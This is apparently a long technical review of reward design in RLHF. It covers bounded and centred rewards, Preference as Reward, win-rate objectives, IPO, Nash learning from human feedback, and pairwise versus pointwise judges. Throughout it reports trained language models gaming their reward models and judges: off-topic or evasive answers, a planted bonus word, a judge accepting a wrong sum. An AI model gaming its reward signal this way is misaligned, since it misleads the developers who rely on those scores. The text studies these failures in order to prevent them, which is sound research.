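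Adding the two LSC rewards multiplies the underlying probabilities, so if the judgements of the two properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the output is good on both. That chance is 81 percent for the balanced output and 45 percent for the other. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the probability of the balanced output relative to the other by 1.8.

The independence has to hold for a given prompt and output. It is doubtful when both reward models were trained on similar data and share a weakness, such as scoring confident answers too highly. An output that gets an inflated score from one model is then more likely to get one from the other, and the product no longer equals the chance of real success on both.

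To isolate this effect, Wang and colleagues also tested the rewards without training. They drew up to 191 outputs from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. An increasing transformation of a single reward cannot change which output scores highest, so any gain has to come from the way the rewards combine. Summing the transformed rewards produced more outputs that beat the starting model's median on both properties than the best of nine weighted sums of the plain rewards. In PPO training, the advantage grew as the policies moved further from the starting model, where the plain sum led to reward hacking.

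The reference values take the place of weights. If the reference for helpfulness is low, the helpfulness reward flattens early, and training then concentrates on harmlessness.

The same problem of compensation affects rubrics, which are checklists that a judge applies to an output. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the usual weighted sum lets a response miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria that must all hold and score each group as a single item. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) keeps the sum but first clips each criterion's score to a range estimated from the typical low and high scores in the current group of outputs. A response then gains nothing from scoring above the upper limit on any criterion. The reward is bounded, and its baseline moves because the limits come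 from the policy's own outputs.

### Preference as Reward

The method that Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward, or PAR, uses the sigmoid without the logarithm:

r_PAR(x, y) = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m)), summed over m = 1 to M

The M reference outputs come from the starting model, and M is 10 by default. Each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that someone would prefer the new output to one of the references, which gives the method its name.

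Two design principles lead to this formula. The reward should have an upper and a lower bound, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off slowly. To test the second principle, Fu and colleagues tried a curve that starts slowly and levels off abruptly. The policy trained with this curve had lower win rates early in training and hacked the reward later.

Most of the experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on prompts from two public preference datasets. The reward model picked the preferred answer in only about 70 percent of test pairs, and the policy trained on its plain scores learned to exploit its errors. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

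The main results are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and a correction for the advantage of longer answers:

| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped scores | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid (LSC) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The second column shows that every method reached about the same policy quality at some point in training, but most then got worse. PAR leads in the first column because it kept that quality. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR does not raise peak performance. Instead, it gives developers a much longer period in which they can stop training and still get a good model.

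That benefit is real, because developers often lack a reliable external measure for deciding when to stop. Still, small gaps in the table deserve little weight. PAR's best checkpoint scores 1.4 points below its final one, which is possible because Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its win rate on a different test set. The 3.8-point gap between PAR and min-max rescaling is not much larger.

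LSC's poor result after one epoch is surprising, since its reward curve has nearly the same shape as PAR's above the reference. For a large lead z, PAR's sigmoid is about 1 − e^(−z) and LSC's log-sigmoid is about −e^(−z), so they differ only by a constant. A more likely cause is that LSC has no lower bound. An output 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10 under LSC, while PAR's reward is never below 0. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the total future reward, which PPO's critic has to predict. Another likely cause is that they set LSC's reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, while PAR averages over ordinary samples, so PAR's reward begins to flatten at lower scores.

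### The bound or the baseline?

PAR's reward is both bounded and relative, and the experiments allow a partial separation of the two.

Subtracting a baseline without bounding the reward does not reduce reward hacking. This follows from the invariance proof. Wang and colleagues confirmed it by training with centred scores and no log-sigmoid, which performed the same as training with plain scores.

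Bounding the reward can help a great deal even without a baseline. Min-max rescaling, which keeps rewards between 0 and 1 without a reference output, came within 4 points of PAR after one epoch. But clipping failed completely, so limiting the reward does not guarantee protection. Min-max rescaling and PAR also shrink the reward relative to the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Without a sweep over β for each method, we can't tell how much of their success comes from this and how much from the shape of the reward.

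When a curve is applied to the score, the baseline matters because it sets where the curve bends. Both teams tried the curve without the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid of the raw score did worse than the raw score itself. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR with a single reference output, and that increasing the number of references from one to ten made little difference.

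The arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores explains why. Suppose the reward model scores all three answers in the example 5 points lower, at −3, −2 and 2. Without a baseline, the sigmoid gives 0.047, 0.119 and 0.881, so the step to the exploit is more than ten times the step to the honest answer. This is worse than using plain scores, because the lower half of the sigmoid bends upwards and magnifies large gains. An offset of 100 points in the other direction would make all three rewards almost 1. With a baseline, the sigmoid's bend stays close to the scores the policy gets, whatever the offset.

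So the bound reduces the incentive to hack, and the baseline makes the bound apply consistently across prompts. The baseline may matter more in long runs. During a second epoch of training, PAR kept its win rate, while the win rates of min-max rescaling and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, fell.

Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts only up to about 0.8. Above that, the verdicts got worse while the estimates kept rising. A chance of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, where the sigmoid still has 64 percent of its maximum slope. The slope doesn't fall to 18 percent of its maximum until the lead reaches 3 points. PAR therefore keeps rewarding gains well beyond the reliable range, though at a declining rate.

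### When flattening the top makes sense

Flattening the reward for large gains is useful if the high scores are the least trustworthy, but *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that high scores matter most. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so an error in the reward for high-scoring outputs has a far greater effect than an equal error for low-scoring ones. In the paper's comparisons, a proxy reward that is wrong about high-scoring outputs gives acceptable win rates while the policy is near the starting model, but the win rate collapses as the policy moves away.

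According to the same analysis, a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly, but flattening the reward discards most of that ranking. If developers can make the reward model more accurate on the best outputs, they may gain more by doing that and continuing to reward larger gains more than by flattening the reward.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) bends the curve the other way. It trains a model to write critiques and rewards each critique for how much the criticised work improves, on a scale from 0 to 1. An improvement from score s to score s′ earns

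log((1 − s + η) / (1 − s′ + η))

where η is a small constant. If η is negligible, going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06 and going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, about twelve times as much. The argument is that the last flaws are the hardest to find, and equal pay would discourage the critic from looking for them. This is sensible if a score of 0.95 really means better work than 0.90. If the scorer can be fooled near the top, this curve pays most for fooling it.

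These methods may instead help mainly by changing the reward for bad outputs. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use a curve from economics that describes how each extra loaf of bread is worth less than the last. Above a threshold, the reward grows only logarithmically, and below it, the penalty is twice as steep as before. They applied the curve to the harmlessness score of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and left the helpfulness score unchanged. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the resulting model on harmlessness in 75 percent of comparisons, and helpfulness was about equal.

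They then removed each half of the curve separately. Removing the flattening at the top had little effect, with harmlessness falling slightly and helpfulness rising slightly. Without the steeper penalty at the bottom, the model began to dodge questions and helpfulness dropped severely. The threshold was the same for every prompt, so these results concern the shape of the curve, not the use of a baseline.

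### Other models and algorithms

Plain scores failed almost completely in PAR's main experiment, and the failure involved both reward hacking and collapse, a different problem in which training breaks down and the proxy score falls along with quality. Fu and colleagues saw hacking followed by collapse when they trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic. The proxy score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. The score then dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 0.40. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 0.74. On the larger Gemma2-9B, the win rate with plain scores fell from about 0.5 to zero within a few hundred steps, and PAR again prevented this.

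Preventing a collapse is valuable, but it has more to do with stability than with incentives. GRPO has no critic whose predictions can go wrong, so it shows more clearly how the bounded reward affects hacking, and there the effect was modest. On Llama3.1-8B, the plain-score policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy score kept rising. PAR's win rate also fell as its proxy score rose, but it ended near 0.62. DPO, which learns directly from recorded preferences and doesn't optimise against a reward model during training, reached about 0.74.

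GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a further reason for the small effect. It already caps the advantage of a lone exploit among equal answers, so the curve can only matter in groups with at least three different scores. Take four poor answers, three honest ones and one exploit:

| Reward before GRPO's normalisation | Poor | Honest | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | −0.63 | 0.00 | +2.53 |
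| Sigmoid of the difference | −0.83 | +0.38 | +2.19 |

With plain scores, the exploit raises the group's mean so much that the honest answers get no advantage. The sigmoid restores some of their reward, but the exploit still has by far the largest advantage in the group.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the plain scores caused no clear collapse. Under GRPO, the plain scores led to a slightly higher win rate than PAR, about 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training made it less sensitive to the form of the reward. A bounded reward may also slow learning when the unbounded one is not yet causing harm.

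Fu and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that reward hacking may be inevitable if training continues indefinitely, and they now say that PAR delays it. The three-answer example gives reason to expect the same, because the exploit still earns the highest reward, 0.989.

### Treating a large gain as a warning

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post describing a small experiment, goes further than flattening the reward and can make a larger gain worth less than a smaller one. Its premise is that good writing depends on many choices working together, so changing a few tokens should rarely improve quality dramatically. If a single token raises the reward dramatically, the increase probably comes from a flaw in the reward model.

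At each position, the algorithm looks up the greedy token, the one to which the policy currently gives the highest probability. It then estimates how far that token's advantage exceeds the advantage of the token that the policy actually sampled. The update to the policy's parameters has two parts:

a · (gradient for the sampled token) + b · (gradient for the greedy token), with a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0

When the greedy token has no excess advantage, b is 0 and a is 1, so the update is ordinary PPO. If the policy gives the greedy token a probability of one half and its excess is one standard deviation, a is still 1 but b is −1, so the update pushes against the greedy token as strongly as it follows the sampled one. Self-critical training, described earlier, uses the greedy output as a baseline for others to beat, whereas this method lowers the probability of a greedy token that beats the others by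 too much.

The test used the 2019 model GPT-2 small and a classifier that scored the sentiment of the model's text between about −0.5 and 0.5. Any text containing the word "Nietzsche" received a bonus score of 1.0 instead. Across 50 models trained with each method, the word appeared in 85 percent of texts from ordinary training and 26 percent from the new algorithm. Sentiment scores without the bonus were about the same for both. The new algorithm took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to run, and its models also began to receive the bonus towards the end of training.

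Readers of the post reasonably objected that the planted flaw was a single token, exactly the kind of shortcut the algorithm looks for. They added that even two different bonus words might cause trouble, because the algorithm penalises only one token at a time, and that a more capable model could find exploits that still work when it makes small mistakes, which would not stand out from neighbouring policies. The algorithm could also penalise a real breakthrough that hinges on a small change, such as correcting one sign in a calculation, because it cannot distinguish this from a hack.

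Outputs that earn a high reward can instead be examined more closely. Baldo and colleagues compared a method called Dynalize with training on plain scores in counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent outputs, labelled by whether their advantage is positive or negative, and looks for undesirable habits among those that training is reinforcing. It writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge deducts 0.5 points from every output that shows that habit.

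After 200 steps, the counselling model scored 3.80 on the external test, compared with 3.37 when trained on plain scores, and the creative-writing model scored 60.5 instead of 54.8. The proxy scores were lower in both cases. Unlike a cap, the penalties don't reduce the reward for other large gains, but they depend on a language model detecting the habit. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common, just as in ordinary training, until a penalty specifically for them took effect.

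## Maximising the share of comparisons won

Preference as Reward, described in the previous section, sets a policy's reward to the estimated chance that someone would prefer its output to a baseline output. The average of that chance over prompts is the policy's win rate. Developers also use win rates to test finished models, so training on the win rate brings the reward closer to the test. But a win rate only measures how often the policy beats the baseline, not by how much.

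### Win rate and its variants

For a prompt x, let P(y beats y₀ | x) be the chance that a judge prefers the policy's output y to the baseline output y₀. Then

win rate = E[P(y beats y₀ | x)]

h-win rate = E[h(P(y beats y₀ | x))]

Both averages run over prompts, the policy's outputs and the baseline's outputs. The h-win rate comes from Zhang and Ranganath, and h can be any strictly increasing function. It stretches some differences in probability and shrinks others. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, three rewards from the earlier sections turn out to be h-win rates that differ only in h:

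| h(p) | Reward for a lead of d points | Method |
|---|---|---|
| log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit | d | Plain subtraction |
| p | σ(d) | Preference as Reward |
| log p | log σ(d) | Log-sigmoid-centred reward |

### Is win rate the only sound measure?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that an h-win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. Their argument has two premises.

Preference consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and a policy and a baseline that each have one fixed output. Here the evaluation must be an increasing function h of the chance that the judge prefers the policy's output.

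Prevalence consistency requires that if a policy behaves like π₁ in 30 percent of cases and like π₂ in the rest, its evaluation is 0.3 times that of π₁ plus 0.7 times that of π₂. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

Every policy and every baseline is a mixture of single outputs, and every set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. Applying the averaging rule once to each of the three therefore turns the simplest case into the formula for the h-win rate.

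The proof is sound, but both premises leave out things that developers may care about. Preference consistency treats the chance of winning as the only relevant fact about two outputs. A chance of 60 percent can mean that everyone finds one output very slightly better, or that 60 percent of people find it far better and the rest find it mildly worse. Single comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so the premise describes the data fairly, but it gives no reason to ignore ratings, test results or measured outcomes when they are available. Zhang and Ranganath accept this limit, since they claim only that other evaluations need further assumptions.

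A measure that satisfies prevalence consistency cannot reward variety. If readers like two stories equally, a policy that alternates between them scores no higher than one that always produces the same story. The creative-writing model described earlier used the word "galactic" in almost every story, but a judge who reads one story at a time would hardly mind. Such a measure also cannot give extra weight to the prompts where the policy does worst. Under the plain win rate, failing completely on one prompt in a thousand lowers the score by at most a thousandth.

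The result also does not specify h, and different choices of h can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy wins 70 percent of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99 percent of the time on three fifths of the prompts and 30 percent of the time on the rest. The second policy has the higher plain win rate, 71.4 percent, and the higher logit win rate. With h = log, the first policy is better, because the logarithm heavily penalises low win probabilities.

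### One optimum for every baseline

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that always gives a highest-scoring output maximises every h-win rate against every baseline. The chance of beating any given baseline output rises with the score of the policy's output, and h rises with that chance, so a highest-scoring output gives the largest value of h against every baseline output.

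The result requires finite scores, a policy flexible enough to give the best output for each prompt, and no KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the judge ranks the exploit first, so the exploit is the best answer for the policy to give whether the baseline is a refusal or an expert's reply.

A KL penalty brings the baseline back in. The best policy is then

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(g(y)/β)

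where g(y) is the average of h(P(y beats y₀ | x)) over the baseline's outputs. With the logit, the baseline only subtracts a constant and cancels. With the plain win rate it doesn't, because the baseline decides where on the sigmoid the policy's outputs fall:

| Baseline's score | Gain from poor to honest | Gain from honest to exploit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.245 | 0.367 | 1.5 |
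| 5 | 0.072 | 0.762 | 10.6 |

The lowest baseline makes the exploit least attractive, but it also leaves little reward for improving the poor answer.

When the policy is constrained, the choice with the highest average score may not have the highest win rate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this happens even though the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Three outputs score 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy must give the worst output twice as often as the best. Mixing those two outputs in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle output. But the middle output beats the mixture in 50.5 percent of comparisons. A strong KL penalty can impose roughly this kind of constraint, because it discourages the policy from changing the ratio between two outputs' probabilities.

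How well training optimises the objective also matters, and in practice it may matter more than the choice of h. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two public preference datasets with PPO. They tried three functions h, four strengths of the KL penalty and three sources for the preference probabilities, including the judge they used for testing. Across the 72 combinations, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34 to 70 percent, and 19 were below 50 percent. The logarithm produced win rates below 50 percent in nine of twelve settings on one dataset and in none on the other. Using the test judge in training did not consistently raise win rates. The amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices did. This correlation is only rough evidence because the losses for different h and β have different scales, but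 the win rates below 50 percent show that many runs ended far from the optimum in the formula.

### Near-certain preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a reason to prefer the plain win rate to the logit. The logit, like the plain scores in the previous section, strongly rewards small gains in outputs that already win almost every time. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the logit is infinite, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, however strong the KL penalty is.

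Unanimous preferences often result from small samples. If 80 percent of people prefer one answer and developers ask three people, there is a 51 percent chance that all three will prefer it. DPO is especially likely to overfit to this apparent unanimity because it trains directly on recorded choices. Conventional training is less likely to do so because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the scores finite.

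Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets h(p) = p, so the reward never exceeds 1 and the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and raters always prefer the first. If the baseline also gives each answer half the time, the first answer wins 3/4 of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and the second wins 1/4. The best policy gives the first answer with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62 percent at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 0.1. If h were the logit, this probability would be 100 percent at both values of β.

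IPO doesn't need a reward model or fresh outputs. For each recorded pair, it minimises

(log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

The policy should favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed amount more than the starting model does. Overshooting that amount is penalised as much as falling short of it, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

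Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair. DPO learned to always give the answer that had won twice, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. These toy problems confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often the flaw harms a language model.

### What a win leaves out

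Suppose that quality is a number and that the judge always picks the better output. The win rate and the mean gain over the baseline can then disagree badly:

| Policy | Win rate | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always gains 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Gains 10 in 60% of cases, loses 0.1 otherwise | 0.6 | 5.96 |
| Gains 0.1 in 90% of cases, loses 100 otherwise | 0.9 | −9.91 |

Win rate ranks the second policy last, although its mean gain is about sixty times that of the first. It ranks the third policy above the second because losing by 100 lowers the win rate no more than losing by 0.1.

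Maximising the win rate also changes which risks the policy is rewarded for taking. A policy that can safely beat the baseline gains nothing by risking that win for a much better result. If its safe answer would narrowly lose, it does better by gambling, because the safe answer scores 0, while a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a narrow win and a 90 percent chance of disaster scores 0.1 on average.

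Choosing another h doesn't recover the margins when the judge is this decisive, because every win probability is 0 or 1 and h can produce only two values. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model reveals something about margins, since a larger lead makes a win more likely. But leads of 10 and 100 points both result in a win practically every time, so no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish them.

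If a policy can identify the best possible output for every prompt and is free to produce it, that output has both the largest gain and the best chance of winning. Winning often and gaining much conflict when something prevents this. A model that rewrites a program may be unable to predict whether a bold change will make the program ten times faster or break it. Training may also improve outputs for some prompts at the expense of others, because all prompts share the same parameters. And a KL penalty can force a compromise, as in the example with three scores.

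### Hard wins and the exploit

One advantage of ignoring margins is that an exploit gets no extra reward for an absurdly high score. In the three-answer example, rewarding hard wins over the fixed baseline of 2.5 gives the poor answer 0 and both the honest answer and the exploit 1. The shared-optimum result doesn't apply here, because the hard-win reward doesn't strictly increase with the score.

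With equal rewards, the exploit and the honest answer keep their original probability ratio of 1 to about 500. As the KL penalty weakens, the best policy approaches 99.8 percent honest answers and 0.2 percent exploits, with a mean true quality of 2.99. The best result from the curved rewards in the previous section was 2.87.

But, as with a capped score, further genuine improvement adds no reward. The result also depends on the baseline, because if it were raised to 3.5, only the exploit would be rewarded. The reward never discourages the exploit, so if chance events in training made it more common, only the KL penalty would counteract the increase.

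Rewarding win rate within a group puts the exploit ahead again. If a group contains one poor answer, one honest answer and one exploit, they win none, one and both of their two comparisons, so their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the group mean leaves the honest answer with an advantage of zero. The size of the exploit's lead no longer affects its reward, but it still gets the highest reward because it ranks first.

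Best-of-N sampling shows the same thing without any training. It draws N outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that this selection depends only on ranks. If F(y) is the share of the starting model's outputs that score below y, and each single output is rare, then

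probability of y under best-of-N ≈ π₀(y | x) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

F(y) is the rate of hard wins over the starting model. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 returns the exploit about 1 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63 percent of the time.

Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, using 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 prompts. As N grew, the score of the selected response kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, so discarding margins did not prevent reward hacking. As a remedy, they choose N by the lower end of a confidence interval for the true improvement over the starting model, and keep N = 1 if no larger value has a positive lower bound. This requires measurements of the true reward, which can't be obtained from ranks alone.

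### Preferences that run in a circle

So far the judge could rank all outputs from worst to best, but a group of people may have no such ranking. Suppose that three equally large groups of raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | C | B | A |
| One third | B | A | C |
| One third | A | C | B |

Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B and two thirds prefer A to C. Munos and colleagues construct a similar case.

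With A as the fixed baseline, the win rates are 1/2 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, so training yields B, even though most raters prefer C to B. A fixed baseline of B would yield C, and a fixed baseline of C would yield A. If developers replaced the baseline with the latest policy after each round, the policy would go from A to B to C and back to A in three rounds, with no net improvement despite a win rate of 67 percent in every round.

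A single score can't represent these preferences, because B would have to score above A, C above B and A above C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the decisive disadvantage of models that derive preferences from scores. The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when there is no cycle. Zhang and Ranganath note that if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78 percent of the time, which may not match real judges' preferences.

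It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites work from 1954 for the view that we cannot assume human preferences are transitive, but Munos and colleagues describe the transitivity of individual preferences as a subject of long-standing research. The example with three groups shows only that cycles can arise from ordinary disagreement.

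### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues respond to cycles by removing the fixed opponent. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the best win rate against whichever opponent is worst for it:

π\* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

This describes a game between two policies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives answers A, B and C one third of the time each and has a win rate of 1/2 against every opponent. If a policy always gives the same answer, an opponent can hold its win rate to 1/3.

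The mixture therefore scores better than the average of its parts, so this worst-case measure breaks the rule of prevalence consistency. Anyone who accepts Nash learning as a sensible goal has a reason to doubt that rule.

With a KL penalty for both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the penalty, which is strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's.

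To train towards the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues use a preference model that reads two outputs and estimates the chance that a person prefers one of them. The policy writes one output and an opponent writes the other. The policy then receives

P(y beats y′ | x) − 1/2 − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

Subtracting 1/2 only reduces noise, like the baselines in the second section. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" introduces Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−m) · π₀^m. Setting m = 0 gives self-play, and m = 1 gives a fixed opponent. For small problems with known preferences, the paper proves that the policy itself approaches the equilibrium, and that its distance from it after T steps is at most proportional to 1/T. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies,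 which would take a lot of memory to store for a language model.

They tested several opponents on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge:

| Training | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Fixed opponent (m = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Self-play (m = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend (m = 0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% |

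The model trained against the fixed starting model beat it 94 percent of the time, but every other trained model beat the starting model more often. The fixed-opponent model also lost to every other trained model, while the blend with m = 0.125 beat every other model. Saturation is a likelier explanation than a cycle in which the fixed-opponent model overfitted to one opponent. A policy that already wins most comparisons has little reward left to gain, whereas an overfitted model would be expected to have the highest win rate against the opponent it trained on. Munos and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method and don't claim that the table shows Nash learning to be superior.

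They also argue that Nash learning better reflects disagreement among raters. When three groups of raters are almost equal in size, a tiny change in their shares can change which answer scores highest. A policy that only maximises the score then switches completely to the new answer, while the Nash mixture changes only slightly. A KL penalty would make the switch more gradual under conventional training too, so the difference is largest when the penalty is weak.

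None of this protects against an exploit that the judge prefers to every other answer. The three-answer example has no cycle, and without a KL penalty the Nash equilibrium is to give the exploit every time.

### Win rates and average welfare

A method that learns from comparisons may serve raters poorly on average, even if they judge correctly what is good for them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this shortfall by dividing the highest average benefit that any permitted policy could achieve by the average benefit from the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations.

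They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(s · (benefit of y − benefit of y′)). The number s measures how reliably users pick what benefits them more. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with unlimited users. For s = 5 this is about 2.5, and for large s it is close to s/2.

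The proof uses a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. With s = 5, one such population has 20 percent of users who get a benefit of 1 from answer a and nothing from the others, and 80 percent who get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only about 62 percent of the time. These effects cancel, so a wins half its comparisons, even though its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. Margins are lost again, this time between people instead of prompts, so with many answers, a method that uses only single comparisons has almost no chance of finding a.

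Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, whatever the KL limit and whichever pairs the users compare, because its policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted opponent. One of those opponents is the policy with the highest average benefit. Since the sigmoid is not too far from a straight line over the relevant range, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against that opponent can't have an average benefit too much lower.

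Conventional training has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at least about s for large s and at most of the order of s². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in s. An example with s = 5 shows how this can happen:

| Answer | Benefit to 97% of users | Benefit to 3% of users | Average benefit | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
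| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | 50% |

If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model gives b a higher score than a. That does no harm if the policy can give c. But if the starting model almost never gives c and the KL limit keeps it rare, the policy has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, although a has more than six times the average benefit and would win 71 percent of direct comparisons with b.

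Training on the win rate against a fixed baseline of c would lead to the same mistake, because it compares the policy with an output that the policy can hardly ever produce. Nash learning avoids this because its opponent is under the same KL limit as the policy, so the comparison between a and b decides the outcome.

These are worst cases, and the ratio may be much lower in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and held back other ratings to measure the benefit directly. They calculated the ratio separately for several groups, and for the worst-served group it averaged 1.28 under Nash learning.

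Their own method reduced that figure to 1.08 by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. This helps when, for example, half of all users benefit only from one answer and half only from another. Any policy that treats everyone alike then achieves an average benefit of 1/2, while a policy that depends on each user's type can achieve 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in it shares a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, because maximising the win rate within that group no longer involves trading one person's strong preference against another's weak one.

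## Whether judges that compare are harder to fool than judges that score

The previous section treated the judge's preferences as fixed, but they may depend on what the judge reads. A judge might give the exploit in the three-answer example a high score when reading it alone, but reject it when reading it next to the honest answer. Relative rewards would then resist reward hacking because the judge makes fewer mistakes, which is unrelated to offsets or curves.

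### What a second answer can reveal

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that a second answer might expose. In a school mathematics problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted the solution.

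A judge that reads only this solution has to find one bad step among several good ones. If it also reads a solution that ends in 41, at least one of the two must be wrong, and they agree on everything except the last sum. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had this in mind when they tested comparison: a correct solution might keep the judge from believing an incorrect one. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge's verdicts supply the reward.)

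A judge that compares two answers also doesn't need a consistent standard for what a score of 6 means. A mistake that affects both answers equally cancels out, as a reward model's offset does.

One argument against comparison is that the judge must pick one solution to reward even when the two are equally good. A scoring judge can give both the same mark, but a comparing judge ends up deciding on tone, length or layout. Such ties are common on problems with right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, two independent solutions differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. For a policy that solves 65 percent of problems overall, the average is at most 46 percent, and it is lower if some problems are much harder than others. In more than half of that policy's pairs, then, both solutions are right or both are wrong.

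### Judges tested without training

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) supports the case for comparison. It tested judges on correct reasoning traces and counterparts written with the help of a hint, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's quality ratings as the truth. Small judges that scored one trace at a time did little better than guessing, but comparisons gave more stable results across judges. The size of the advantage is unclear because the study reports accuracy for single scores and ranking measures for comparisons.

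Comparison doesn't help much when the two outputs are nearly equal. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested judges on runs of a simulated lander whose true rewards were known. The judges ranked pairs almost perfectly when one of the two landers had crashed, but scoring, ranking and direct comparison were all near chance when the true rewards were close.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked at what decides such close cases. They rewrote responses that followed three formatting instructions to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without breaking any instruction. They asked four open models to judge only how well each version followed the instructions, so the right verdict was always a tie.

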